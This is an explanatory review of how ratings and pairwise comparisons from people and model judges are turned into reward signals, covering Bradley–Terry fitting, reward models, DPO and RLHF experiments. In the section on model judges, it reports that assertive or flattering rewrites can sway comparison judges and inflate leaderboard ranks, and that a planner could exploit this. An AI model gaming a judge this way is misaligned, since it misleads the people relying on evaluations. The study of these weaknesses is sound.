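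Lawyers saved a lot of time by comparing answers instead of scoring them, even though they had long documents to read. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers with 3 to 35 years' experience to judge answers to 30 tasks, such as drafting questions for a client interview or revising a clause in a client's favour. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to each task at three levels of quality, following instructions to show excellent, good or intermediate depth, precision, judgement and so on. Each lawyer scored three answers per task on some tasks, using a rubric (a list of criteria that legal experts had written for that task), and compared three answers in pairs on others.

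The lawyers' comparisons matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, while the order implied by their rubric scores matched it 54.2% of the time. The median time was 1.92 minutes for a comparison and 4.73 minutes for a rubric score. Each task had three answers, which make three pairs, so the lawyers gave the same number of judgements per task with either method.

Part of this advantage may come from length. The better answers were usually longer, which is easy to notice when two answers are side by side. The researchers regenerated the worse answer in 300 pairs to reverse which answer was longer, and had lawyers judge the new pairs. They estimated that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over guessing was associated with length. If that share applies to all the comparisons, removing it would leave them right about 56% of the time, barely more often than the rubrics. It isn't clear that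 it should be removed, though, because a legal answer that deals with more unusual cases will be longer for a good reason.

The experiment also doesn't test the simplest alternative, a single overall mark for each answer. A rubric can fail because the people who wrote it didn't foresee which differences between answers would matter. When Yang and colleagues compared answers of different quality on one criterion at a time, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. An overall mark might have picked up differences that the criteria missed. But a rubric gives reasons for a score, which neither an overall mark nor a comparison does.

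### When ratings and comparisons contradict each other

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) checked whether ratings and comparisons lead to the same training data for language models. They collected ratings from 1 to 7 for answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small model, and separately collected choices between pairs of the same answers, with "equal" allowed as a choice. In 500 pairs judged by people, the order implied by the ratings differed from the direct choice about 60% of the time. The result was about the same when GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, did the judging.

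In most of these disagreements, one method produced a tie and the other didn't. The two methods picked opposite winners in 14.2% of the human pairs, which is about a third of the pairs in which both picked a winner.

People also disagree with each other when they use the same method. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choice with the majority view of three others, counting a tie against a choice as half an agreement, and found 62.7% agreement. Ratings and direct choices agreed about 63% of the time when counted the same way. So much of the contradiction between ratings and choices may be ordinary disagreement between people rather than an effect of how the researchers asked.

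Their other main finding is that the better type of training feedback depended on how people evaluated the answers. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. People then judged the picks against answers from a reference model. When people compared answers directly, the comparison-trained reward model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings-trained one raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the ratings-trained model did slightly better, raising the win rate by 5.0 points versus 4.3. An experiment that trains a system on comparisons and then evaluates it by comparisons may therefore exaggerate the benefit of comparing.

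### Model judges

Developers now often use language models as judges in place of people. Yang and colleagues tested eight such judges on the lawyers' tasks, and all eight recovered the intended order more often by comparing answers than by scoring them with rubrics.

Comparing can also make a model judge easier to mislead. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering. That model was told not to change the facts or correct any mistakes. Judges that compared the answers switched to the rewritten one in about 35% of cases, versus about 9% for judges that scored each answer from 1 to 7.

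When two answers followed their instructions equally well, the same judges gave them identical scores between 85% and 93% of the time. When comparing the answers directly, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although they had the option.

A judge that gives most answers the same score might be hard to mislead only because it detects few differences between them. To test the judges on real differences, Tripathi and colleagues paired answers that followed all the formatting instructions with answers that broke one, two or three. Judges usually identified the better answer whether they compared or scored. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, accuracy fell sharply for comparisons but stayed about the same for scores. The fall was largest when the worse answer broke only one or two instructions.

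Someone trying to do well on the test can exploit this weakness. Tripathi and colleagues took the lowest-ranked models on a leaderboard and made their answers more assertive. The models rose considerably in the ranking based on comparisons, but much less in the one based on scores. A planner that optimises for a judge's comparisons could exploit the weakness in the same way.

The results for lawyers' tasks and formatting rules may be compatible. A judge can check whether an answer has exactly three paragraphs without seeing another answer, so a comparison adds little except distraction. Nobody can check the overall quality of legal advice that way. A side-by-side comparison probably makes every difference between two answers more noticeable, including a better argument, a more confident tone and an extra page. This helps the judge when the difference matters, but irrelevant differences make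 the judgment worse. Tripathi and colleagues used open models from 2024 with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not hold for current judges.

A system that must judge a constant stream of new items can't make many comparisons for each one. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications*, therefore use comparisons to build a scale and scores to apply it. Several large models vote on questions such as which of two requests a particular person would find more harmful, and an Elo system turns the votes into ratings. About 50 to 60 comparisons per item are enough. The researchers then train a smaller model to reproduce the order, so it can score a new item in one step.

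In a test of predicting people's own ratings of harm on a scale from 0 to 1, the model trained on comparisons was off by 0.166 on average. The same base model, given only examples, was off by 0.203. The best general-purpose model in the test, Kimi-K3, was off by 0.168, a difference too small to show which of the two is more accurate. So a model can learn from comparisons and still produce useful scores.

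### Collecting both

Ratings can also be combined with comparisons. Fageot and colleagues do this by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary reference item. A thumbs-up means the item beat the reference, and a thumbs-down means it lost. This puts both kinds of answer on one scale. It also explains why ratings are bad at separating the best items, since those all beat the reference easily.

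Fageot and colleagues simulated people judging 100 items. When a comparison used as much of the budget as a rating and the program chose items at random, mixing the two gave no benefit, and comparisons alone did slightly better. The researchers then looked for a setting where mixing would help, and found one in which errors about the top items mattered most and the program used early ratings to decide which items to compare. There, with each comparison using eight times as much of the budget as a rating, the weighted correlation with the true scores was about 0.6 for either method alone and more than 0.9 for both together. Spending anywhere from 10% to 90% of the budget on comparisons worked about equally well. But this result required a budget equivalent to 1,000 ratings per item, which few projects could manage.

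Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, simulated picking the best few of between 10 and 160 candidates on a much smaller budget, equivalent to four ratings per candidate. They assumed that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating was 75% accurate and a comparison 85% accurate, and measured how far the chosen candidates fell short of the best ones. The shortfall with ratings alone was between 1.34 and 15.9 times as large as with a mixture of ratings and comparisons that the program adjusted as it went.

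Comparisons alone did about as well as the mixture when a comparison cost twice as much as a rating. When it cost three times as much, the shortfall grew by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% with the mixture. Ratings were worth collecting mainly because they were cheap. In one typical case, the program spent the first half of its budget mostly on ratings, then gradually switched to comparing candidates near the cut-off.

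Both studies used a formula to simulate people's answers, and real people may not follow it as closely. Goldberger and Rudi tested what happens when some of their assumptions are wrong. Making half the raters strict and the other half lenient changed the shortfall by less than 7%, but when people were much more accurate than assumed, the program did up to 74% worse than it could have. So it's worth measuring people's accuracy before deciding how to divide a budget.

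### Choosing a method

Even an accurate comparison doesn't show whether either option is good enough. For example, a person can correctly say which of two plans for cleaning a kitchen is better even if both end with broken plates. Goldberger and Rudi note that comparisons contain no information about the average quality of the items. Someone choosing the best of ten entries for a prize doesn't need that information, but it is necessary for deciding whether to let a robot into the kitchen. The person deciding could ask for a rating against a fixed standard, or for a comparison with an outcome that people already consider just acceptable.

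Scores are the better choice if a decision depends on a threshold like this, or if a judge can check each item against a clear rule. If people can judge the items only as a whole and the aim is to rank them, comparisons are the better starting point. Shah and colleagues recommend first running a small trial of both methods on items whose true values are known, to see which is less noisy. The trial should measure accuracy per hour as well as per answer, since a lawyer made about 31 comparisons or 13 rubric scores in an hour. It should also include some pairs in which the worse item is longer or more confident, to test whether judges are responding to quality or style. If there are many items and only the best few matter, people can rate all of them quickly and spend the rest of their time comparing the top ones.

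## How do comparisons become an objective that a planner can optimise?

A set of comparisons is a list of winners and losers, which a planner can't maximise. The usual solution is to find the hidden scores that make people's answers most likely, then give the planner those scores as its objective.

### Fitting three plans by hand

Suppose a kitchen robot has three plans, A, B and C. People choose A over B in 75 of 100 comparisons, and B over C in 90 of 100.

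The Bradley–Terry model turns the gap between two hidden scores into a probability for each answer. Multiplying the probabilities of all 200 answers gives the likelihood, and the best scores are the ones that make it largest. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to compute, so programs take the logarithm and reverse the sign. They then minimise

loss = the sum over all answers of −ln σ(r_winner − r_loser),

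where σ is the logistic function. Machine-learning researchers call this the cross-entropy loss. An answer to which the model gave a 96% chance adds about 0.04 to the loss, while an answer to which it gave a 4% chance adds more than 3.

If A and B have equal scores, the average loss per answer is 0.69. If A leads by 2, its predicted chance of winning is 88%, and the 25 answers in B's favour keep the average loss at 0.63. The loss is lowest, at 0.56, when A leads by 1.10, which makes its predicted chance exactly 75%. This lead is the natural logarithm of the odds. A beat B by 3 to 1, and ln 3 ≈ 1.10. B beat C by 9 to 1, so B's lead over C is ln 9 ≈ 2.20.

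Only the gaps between scores matter, so C's score can be set to 0. That puts B at 2.20 and A at 3.30. The model also predicts the result for A and C, which nobody has compared. A gap of 3.30 means odds of 27 to 1, so A should beat C 27 times out of 28, or about 96% of the time.

### When the answers contradict the prediction

Now suppose people compare A with C 100 times, and A wins only 80. No three scores can reproduce all the results, and the best fit puts C at 0, B at 1.44 and A at 2.10.

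| Pair | People's choices | Prediction from the first two pairs | Prediction from all three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 75% | 66% |
| B over C | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| A over C | 80% | 96% | 89% |

The order is the same as before, so a planner choosing among the three would still pick A. But the fit isn't guaranteed to preserve the order. When people compare every pair equally often, it ranks plans by their total wins. If A had won only 40 of its 100 comparisons with C, A and B would have had 115 wins each, and the fit would have given them the same score, even though people chose A over B three times out of four.

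Whether the mismatch matters depends on the number of answers. With 20 answers per pair, chance would produce a mismatch at least as large as the one in the table about 6% of the time. With 100, it would do so less than 0.01% of the time. In that case, the assumption that each plan has a single score is probably wrong, and collecting more answers won't help. For example, people may be judging different pairs by different features. The first two pairs alone can't show this problem, because two gaps can always fit two percentages exactly. This is why it's useful to compare some pairs whose results the model can already predict.

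If A beats B every time, widening the gap between their scores always lowers the loss, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Shah and colleagues avoid this by limiting the size of the scores in advance. The fitting problem is convex, so a program can't get stuck at a minimum that isn't the best one.

### Scoring plans that nobody has compared

A planner usually considers far more plans than people can compare. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts two uses of the Bradley–Terry model. In a chatbot arena, people made more than 1.7 million comparisons between 130 language models, enough to give each model its own score. But when developers train a language model, each answer typically appears in only one comparison. That is too few to score each answer separately, and separate scores wouldn't help with new answers.

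The remedy is to calculate scores from features. Suppose plan C cleans one surface and breaks a cup, B cleans one surface and breaks nothing, and A cleans two surfaces and breaks nothing. In the first fit, each extra clean surface adds 1.10 to a plan's score and each broken cup subtracts 2.20. A new plan D cleans four surfaces but breaks two cups. Compared with C, which scores 0, D gains 3.30 for three more clean surfaces and loses 2.20 for one more broken cup, so its score is 1.10. The model predicts that B would beat D 75% of the time, even though nobody has seen D.

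This prediction assumes that the fourth clean surface is worth as much as the second, but a neural network can learn more complicated relationships. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard design for language models. Developers take a language model and add a final layer that outputs one number instead of the next word. They run the preferred answer and the rejected answer through the same network, take the difference between the two numbers and apply the loss above. They usually go through the data only once, because the network would otherwise start to memorise it.

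Developers can also ask people to rank several answers to one question. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, one of its early models, with four to nine answers per question, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from the same question overlap so much that the network overfitted when OpenAI shuffled them into the rest of the data. OpenAI solved this by processing all the pairs from one question together and averaging their losses.

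An agent needs a reward at each step, but people compare whole segments. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) explains the usual approach, in which a network predicts a reward for every step and a segment's score is the sum of those rewards. If people keep preferring segments in which the robot doesn't drop a plate, the network can reduce its loss by predicting a low reward for steps in which it drops one.

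Sun and colleagues prove that a network's predicted gaps approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows, provided that the true score varies smoothly with the features and few comparisons are very one-sided. The proof also assumes that the features contain everything that affects the score. If the robot's description of a plan leaves out broken cups, the robot can't learn to avoid them, however many comparisons people make.

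### Giving the scores to the planner

A planner with a list of candidate plans can score them all and pick the one with the highest score. With a language model, this means generating N answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, which is called best-of-N. An agent can instead use the predicted rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning, as Christiano and colleagues' agents did.

Developers of language models usually add a penalty for changing the model too much. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

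average r(y) − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where r(y) is the score of answer y, π is the set of probabilities with which the model gives each answer, and π_ref is the same for the original model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the two sets of probabilities are apart. The penalty keeps the model close to the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate. It also stops the model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

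This objective has an exact solution:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the robot originally picks each of its three plans a third of the time, and their scores are 3.30, 2.20 and 0. With β = 1, the plans get weights of 27, 9 and 1, so the robot should choose A 73% of the time, B 24% and C 3%. With β = 0.5, it should choose A 90% of the time. A small β therefore makes sense only if the scores are trustworthy.

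### Which pairs should people compare?

The comparison graph has a dot for each plan and a line between any two plans that people have compared. It has to be connected, meaning that a path of lines joins every plan to every other. If people compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the two pairs, adding 10 to the scores of both A and B doesn't change the predictions for either pair, so the data can't show whether A is better than C. Shah and colleagues had to leave their age-guessing task out of part of their analysis because its graph was not connected.

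Even when the comparison graph is connected, its shape affects the error. Shah and colleagues' error formula for comparisons applies when people compare every pair equally often. The total error over all d plans is then of order d²σ²/n, where n is the number of answers and σ is the noise. If the plans form two equal clusters, with every pair compared inside each cluster but only one pair compared across them, the total error is of order d³σ²/n.

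Suppose 100 plans form two clusters of 50, and people compare all 2,450 pairs within the clusters but only one pair across them. If they compare each of these pairs equally often, only one answer in 2,451 bears directly on which cluster is better. An error in estimating the gap between the clusters shifts the scores of 50 plans at once. When the plans' scores are close together, people would need to give about 14 times as many answers for the same accuracy as if they compared all 4,950 possible pairs equally often.

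They don't have to compare all 4,950 pairs to avoid this. The error is also of order d²σ²/n when each plan is compared with only a few others, as long as the pairs are well spread out. Comparing each of the 100 plans with six others takes 300 different pairs, and choosing them at random usually spreads them well enough.

For a language model, people normally compare two answers to the same question, so the graph has a separate piece for each question. This is harmless in itself, because the model never has to choose between answers to different questions. But a model's answers to the same question are often about equally good, which makes people's choices between them unreliable. Sun and colleagues simulated people's choices with an existing reward model and found that comparing answers to different questions gave better results, especially when answers to the same question were of similar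 quality. However, the simulated judge could compare a recipe with a poem as easily as two poems, and people may not be able to.

### Asking where the hypotheses disagree

A planner can learn faster if it chooses each question based on the previous answers. Suppose the kitchen robot knows that people like clean surfaces and dislike broken cups, but doesn't know how many extra clean surfaces make up for one broken cup. The number could be anything from 0 to 8. Asking whether four extra clean surfaces make up for a broken cup is useful because either answer rules out half the range. Five error-free answers to questions that halve the range would narrow it to a quarter of a surface. Asking about two plans that break nothing wouldn't narrow it at all, because people would prefer the plan with more clean surfaces whatever the number is.

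*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to many features at once. The system generates the pair of trajectories whose comparison should rule out the most reward functions. In a driving task, it found the right reward function faster than systems that didn't choose their questions this way. Christiano and colleagues chose questions more simply, by training several reward models and asking about the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most.

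But people may not be able to answer the question that best divides the hypotheses. If a broken cup is worth exactly two clean surfaces, the robot's second question will be whether two extra surfaces make up for a cup. A person who finds the plans equally good will answer at random, and the robot will discard half of its remaining range for no reason. *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for this kind of learning, says that Sadigh and colleagues' method often presents people with very similar trajectories. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) recommends choosing questions by information gain instead, which also accounts for how confidently a person could answer. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) reports that this works consistently better. Letting people answer "about equal" also helps.

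Choosing questions well can greatly reduce the number needed. There are so many ways to order 100 plans that sorting them takes at least 525 comparisons, even if every answer is correct. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) considers people who rank items by how close they are to some ideal in a few known features. Adding up weighted features, as in the kitchen example, is a special case. With three features, only about 19 billion orders of 100 plans are possible, and 35 well-chosen questions could in principle be enough to identify the right one. The paper's method skips any question whose answer follows from earlier ones. In simulations with 100 items and perfect answers, it never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum, which would be about 70 questions here. With randomly chosen pairs, people would have to compare nearly all 4,950 pairs to determine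 the exact order.

The saving was much smaller when Jamieson and Nowak tested a version of their method on people's judgements of how similar 100 sounds were. Asking the same person again may produce the same mistake, so this version checks a doubtful pair indirectly, by comparing both items with others that seem to lie between them. It used 14.5% of all pairs when it described each sound with two features and 18.5% with three, or roughly 720 and 920 questions. Its rankings still disagreed with people's judgements on about 30% of pairs. An arrangement based on all the judgements disagreed on 21% to 23%, so much of the error came from people's inconsistency or from features that didn't fully explain their choices.

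### Doing without a reward model

Some planners don't need fitted scores. Jamieson and Nowak give the example of an optician who shows a patient one lens after another and asks whether each is better or worse. There are millions of possible prescriptions, but a handful of questions is enough because the optician knows how the prescriptions relate to each other. Without such knowledge, a planner can still find the best of 100 plans through a knockout tournament of 99 error-free comparisons, far fewer than it would need to sort them all.

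Asking a person to compare options works well for a single decision, such as choosing a pair of glasses. A robot that makes hundreds of decisions an hour can't ask a person about each one, so it needs a way to generalise from past answers. It could learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions, directly from the comparisons. Zhang and colleagues list systems from 2012 and 2013 that did this.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, is a way of doing this for language models. It relies on the exact solution given above. With β = 1, the robot chose A 73% of the time and B 24%. It started out choosing them equally often, so the ratio of 3 to 1 shows that A's score is ln 3, or 1.10, higher than B's. The policy already contains the gaps between the scores. In general,

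r(y) = β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z.

The last term is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Putting the rest into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss for one comparison, in which people preferred answer w to answer l:

−ln σ(β ln[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β ln[π(l)/π_ref(l)]).

Developers can minimise this loss directly by adjusting the language model, without reinforcement learning. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with larger changes if the model currently favours the rejected answer. The penalty for changing too much remains, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, because the loss compares every probability with the original model's.

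Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 chose the DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts over human-written ones about 61% of the time, versus 57% for a model trained by reinforcement learning on a reward model. When people compared the two models' summaries directly, they preferred the DPO model's 58% of the time.

DPO still fits Bradley–Terry scores, so it makes the same compromise as before when people's comparisons contradict one another. A separate reward model would also be useful after training, because it can pick the best of many new answers. Sun and colleagues cite later work in which the two-stage method performed better than direct methods.

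### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley–Terry model does more than a planner needs. The model is fitted to predict how often people will prefer one answer to another, but a planner that picks the best of 500 answers only needs a way to identify the best one. If the true scores are 3.30, 2.20 and 0, the planner will make the same choice with scores of 10, 1 and 0, or any others in the same order. So a Bradley–Terry reward model that fits well is sufficient, but other methods that get the order right work just as well.

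The proposed alternative ignores the pairing. It labels each answer as a winner or a loser, trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label, and uses the classifier's confidence that an answer won as the score. This works if answers are paired at random. If one answer were compared only with excellent answers and another only with poor ones, their wins and losses would be misleading.

An experiment with more than 12,000 runs compared Bradley–Terry models with classifiers. An existing reward model replaced human judges, and the fitted models picked the best of 500 answers. The classifiers usually picked better answers, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The simulated judges' mistakes followed the logistic curve that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, so the classifiers' advantage can't have come from a mistake in that assumption. Real people's mistakes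 may follow a different pattern, and the experiment doesn't show which method would work better with them.

Sun and colleagues say the right order is enough for methods that pick the best of a sample and for contextual bandits, where each situation requires one choice that doesn't affect the next situation. But a planner that has to average scores needs more than the right order. Suppose the kitchen robot can carry out plan B for certain or try a risky plan that is equally likely to turn out like A or C. With the fitted scores, the risky plan averages 1.65 and B scores 2.20, so the robot should choose B. With scores of 10, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, the risky plan averages 5 and B scores only 1, so the robot should choose the risky plan.

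The same problem arises for an agent that adds up rewards over many steps, because the sizes of the gaps determine whether several small gains outweigh one large loss. It also affects a language model trained with the penalty above, because those sizes determine how far the model should move from its original behaviour. The link function matters for these planners because it determines the sizes of the gaps.

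## Does an agent trained on comparisons do as well as one given the true score?

An agent that learns from comparisons optimises scores fitted to them, so it may do worse than an agent given the true scores. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments with hidden rewards, agents that learned from comparisons nearly matched those given the true reward on the simulated robots, but on only some of the Atari games.

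### Acting, asking and fitting at the same time

The system runs three processes at once. In the first, the agent acts and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to increase the reward predicted by a reward model. In the second, the system picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person, who can choose either clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell". In the third, the system refits the reward model to these answers. The agent then changes its behaviour to suit the new predictions, which produces new clips to compare.

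The reward model follows Bradley–Terry with one change. On the logistic curve, a clip that is far enough ahead should practically never lose. But people sometimes press the wrong key however different the clips are, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. The formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 × σ(r_A − r_B) + 0.05,

which never rises above 95%. Suppose clip A leads by 10 and a tired contractor picks B. Without the change, this one answer would add 10 to the loss, as much as 14 answers about evenly matched clips. With the change it adds only 3, so a single slip distorts the scores much less.

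Collecting comparisons throughout training was important. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the reward model learned only part of the task, because it had no data on the agent's later behavior. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same volley went on indefinitely.

Clips also worked better than single frames, which needed many more comparisons for the same result. People took a while to understand even a very short clip, and beyond that, the time they needed grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers therefore used the shortest clips for which people spent most of their time watching.

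### Nearly as good on robots, mixed on Atari

The robot experiments covered eight tasks, such as making a simulated walker move to the right. Christiano and colleagues first removed anything that might reveal the goal, including the usual rule that an episode ends when the robot falls over, which hints that falling is bad. They trained some agents on the true reward, some on people's comparisons, and some on synthetic comparisons, which a program computed from the true reward without error.

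Agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true reward, but improved less steadily. Human answers ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, depending on the task. Agents trained on 1,400 synthetic comparisons did slightly better on average than those trained on the true reward.

An agent trained on comparisons can do better than one trained on the true reward, even when the true reward is the measure of success, because a reward can define the right goal and still be hard to learn from. Christiano and colleagues suggest that their reward model gave credit to behaviour that usually comes shortly before a high reward, so the agent was rewarded sooner. People can help in the same way. In a task with a four-legged robot, the instructions told contractors to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and their answers worked significantly better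 than synthetic ones. The true reward also included a hand-written bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

For the seven Atari games, Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score on the screen and collected 5,500 human comparisons per game. On BeamRider and Pong, agents matched or came close to those trained on the true reward after 3,300 synthetic comparisons. On Seaquest and Qbert they reached that level more slowly, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never matched the agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on human comparisons usually did as well as those trained on synthetic ones or slightly worse, and 5,500 human comparisons often worked about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. On Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

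On Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human comparisons did better than the one trained on the true reward. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely receives any true reward. The contractors preferred clips in which the agent got closer to overtaking, so it could learn from their feedback.

Christiano and colleagues ran each task only once with human answers, while the other results are averages of three to five runs. A difference on one game could therefore be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for the overall pattern on the robots.

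The method is meant to teach tasks that have no reward function, and the researchers tested it on three of them. One was the backflip, which took 900 comparisons. In another, a two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. In the third, an agent playing Enduro learned after about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes of scenery confused it. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and could judge the results only by watching.

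The researchers estimated that the human time for 5,000 comparisons on an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Reducing the number of comparisons further would have saved little money.

### A perfect scoring oracle does worse

Christiano and colleagues also tested comparisons against scores. For the scores, an oracle gave the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict it by minimising the squared error. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than learning from synthetic comparisons. On Atari, the two methods gave quite different results, but neither was consistently better.

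The exact scores contained all the information in the comparisons and more, so the trouble must have come from how the model learned from the scores. The researchers attribute it to the rewards varying greatly in size, which makes them hard to predict with a squared error. Suppose three clips have total rewards of 1, 2 and 200. A model that predicts 1, 2 and 190 has the right order but a squared error of 100. A model that predicts 2, 1 and 200 swaps the first two clips but has a squared error of only 2. Training therefore concentrates on the large reward, even if the agent is still a beginner and mostly needs the model to rank poor attempts correctly. With comparisons, predicting 190 instead of 200 barely changes the loss, because either number puts the third clip far ahead.

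The Atari results fit this explanation. The researchers limited the reward at each step in those games to between −1 and 1, so no clip could dominate the error. They couldn't do this for the robots, because the relative sizes of the rewards matter in those tasks.

The test used no human raters, and its scores had no errors. It shows that exact scores can be harder for a neural network to fit, but not that people give better comparisons than scores. The researchers found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, which was their main reason for using comparisons, but they reported no measurements of this difference.

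If the scale of the rewards was the problem, a method that learns from scores but ignores their scale should do better. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) tested such a method in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*. It uses ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", numbered 0, 1 and 2. The program takes one clip with each rating, ranks the three from 0 to 2 by predicted reward, and averages the squared differences between rank and rating. If the model ranks the good clip highest but swaps the other two, those two are each one place off, and the loss is (0 + 1 + 1)/3. The loss depends only on the order of the predicted rewards, so their size doesn't matter.

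Kharyal and colleagues compared this method with an earlier rating method and three comparison methods on six simulated robot tasks. It did at least as well as the others on every task. It learned significantly faster than all of them in three tasks and reached a higher final reward in four. Every method received the same number of answers, which favored ratings because a rating with several levels can convey more than a comparison. But counting answers doesn't reflect that a person has to watch only one clip to give a rating, instead of two to make a comparison. A program computed all the answers from the true reward, so the experiment leaves out the mistakes and shifting standards of real raters.

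### Half an hour of ratings or half an hour of comparisons

White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, recruited 20 people to teach one of three robots from Christiano and colleagues' experiments. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips, in random order. The clips were again one to two seconds long.

Participants gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. The gap was largest for a running robot called Cheetah, where the two clips in a pair often looked very similar. Participants also found comparing more demanding and discouraging than rating.

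On Cheetah, the agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, and on a swimming robot they did better. The third robot had to do a backflip. White and colleagues watched the best result from each method and preferred the one trained on ratings. With six or seven people per robot and large differences between them, this is weak evidence that ratings are better. One participant's ratings produced a Cheetah agent that did far worse than all the others. But the experiment counts against the idea that comparisons save time on short clips. It also used the easiest possible rating scale, since calling a clip good or bad takes less thought than choosing a number and makes a rater's standards less likely to drift.

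### Turning comparisons into rewards for any learner

Experiments can't show whether comparisons would work as well on tasks that nobody has tried. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, proved that under certain assumptions they would. Their proof uses an interface between people and a learner, meaning any reinforcement-learning program that expects a reward for each trajectory it tries. The learner works as usual, and the interface supplies the rewards:

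1. The learner acts at random once, and the interface keeps the resulting trajectory as a fixed reference. The interface also starts with a list of every reward function that might be the true one.
2. When the learner tries a new trajectory, the interface calculates how much better it is than the reference under each function on the list. If they all nearly agree, the interface returns that difference as the reward, and nobody has to answer a question.
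3. If they disagree, people compare the new trajectory with the reference many times. The interface uses the link function in reverse to turn the share of wins into a difference in reward, and returns that.
4. The interface then removes from the list any function that fits the measured differences badly.

Suppose people prefer a kitchen robot's new plan to the reference in 75 of 100 comparisons. The Bradley–Terry link then gives the new plan a reward of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 relative to the reference. If the reference's true score is 5, every reward the interface returns is about 5 too low, but the best behaviour is the same.

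The interface needs fewer human comparisons because one answer can determine the reward of many trajectories. Suppose earlier answers have established the value of a clean surface but not the penalty for a broken cup. The interface can score any plan that breaks as many cups as the reference without new comparisons. The first plan that breaks an extra cup requires a round of comparisons, but those also establish the penalty per cup for every later plan. The robot might try a million plans and need human comparisons for only a few.

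Their Theorem 4 makes this precise. Suppose a learner would find a policy within ε of the best after C trajectories, even if every reward it received were wrong by up to g. With the interface, it still needs only C trajectories, and the number of comparisons is at most of order

d² / (α²g²),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the eluder dimension, which measures how many times, in the worst case, a new trajectory can come as a surprise before the reward function is known. For a reward that adds up weighted features, d is roughly the number of features. α is the smallest slope of the link function over the range of possible differences in reward. The chance that the whole procedure fails is at most twice the learner's own.

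C doesn't appear in the formula for the number of comparisons. A robot may need a huge number of attempts to find its way around a complicated building, but if people only care whether it delivers the parcel intact, it needs no more comparisons there than in a simple building.

The proof assumes that a true reward function exists and is on the interface's initial list, that people's answers follow a link function the interface knows, and that each repeat of a question gets an independent answer. Wang, Liu and Jin prove that if the link function is unknown, or its slope has no lower limit, it can be impossible to tell which policy is best. The learner must also tolerate small errors in its rewards, but this is a mild requirement, and they show how to adapt learners that don't meet it.

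The most serious practical limit is the slope of the logistic curve, which is 0.25 where two trajectories are equally good, 0.0066 where one leads by 5, and 0.000045 where it leads by 10. Because the bound contains 1/α², doubling the range of differences from 5 to 10 makes the bound about 21,000 times larger through this factor alone. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) mentions the same problem with ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting, where the data needed can grow exponentially with the largest reward.

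Using a random trajectory as the reference makes this worse. That trajectory is probably bad, so once the learner becomes competent, its trajectories will beat the reference nearly every time. People's answers then provide almost no information about which of two good trajectories is better. In Christiano and colleagues' system, people compare the agent's clips with each other, so more of the comparisons remain informative as the agent improves.

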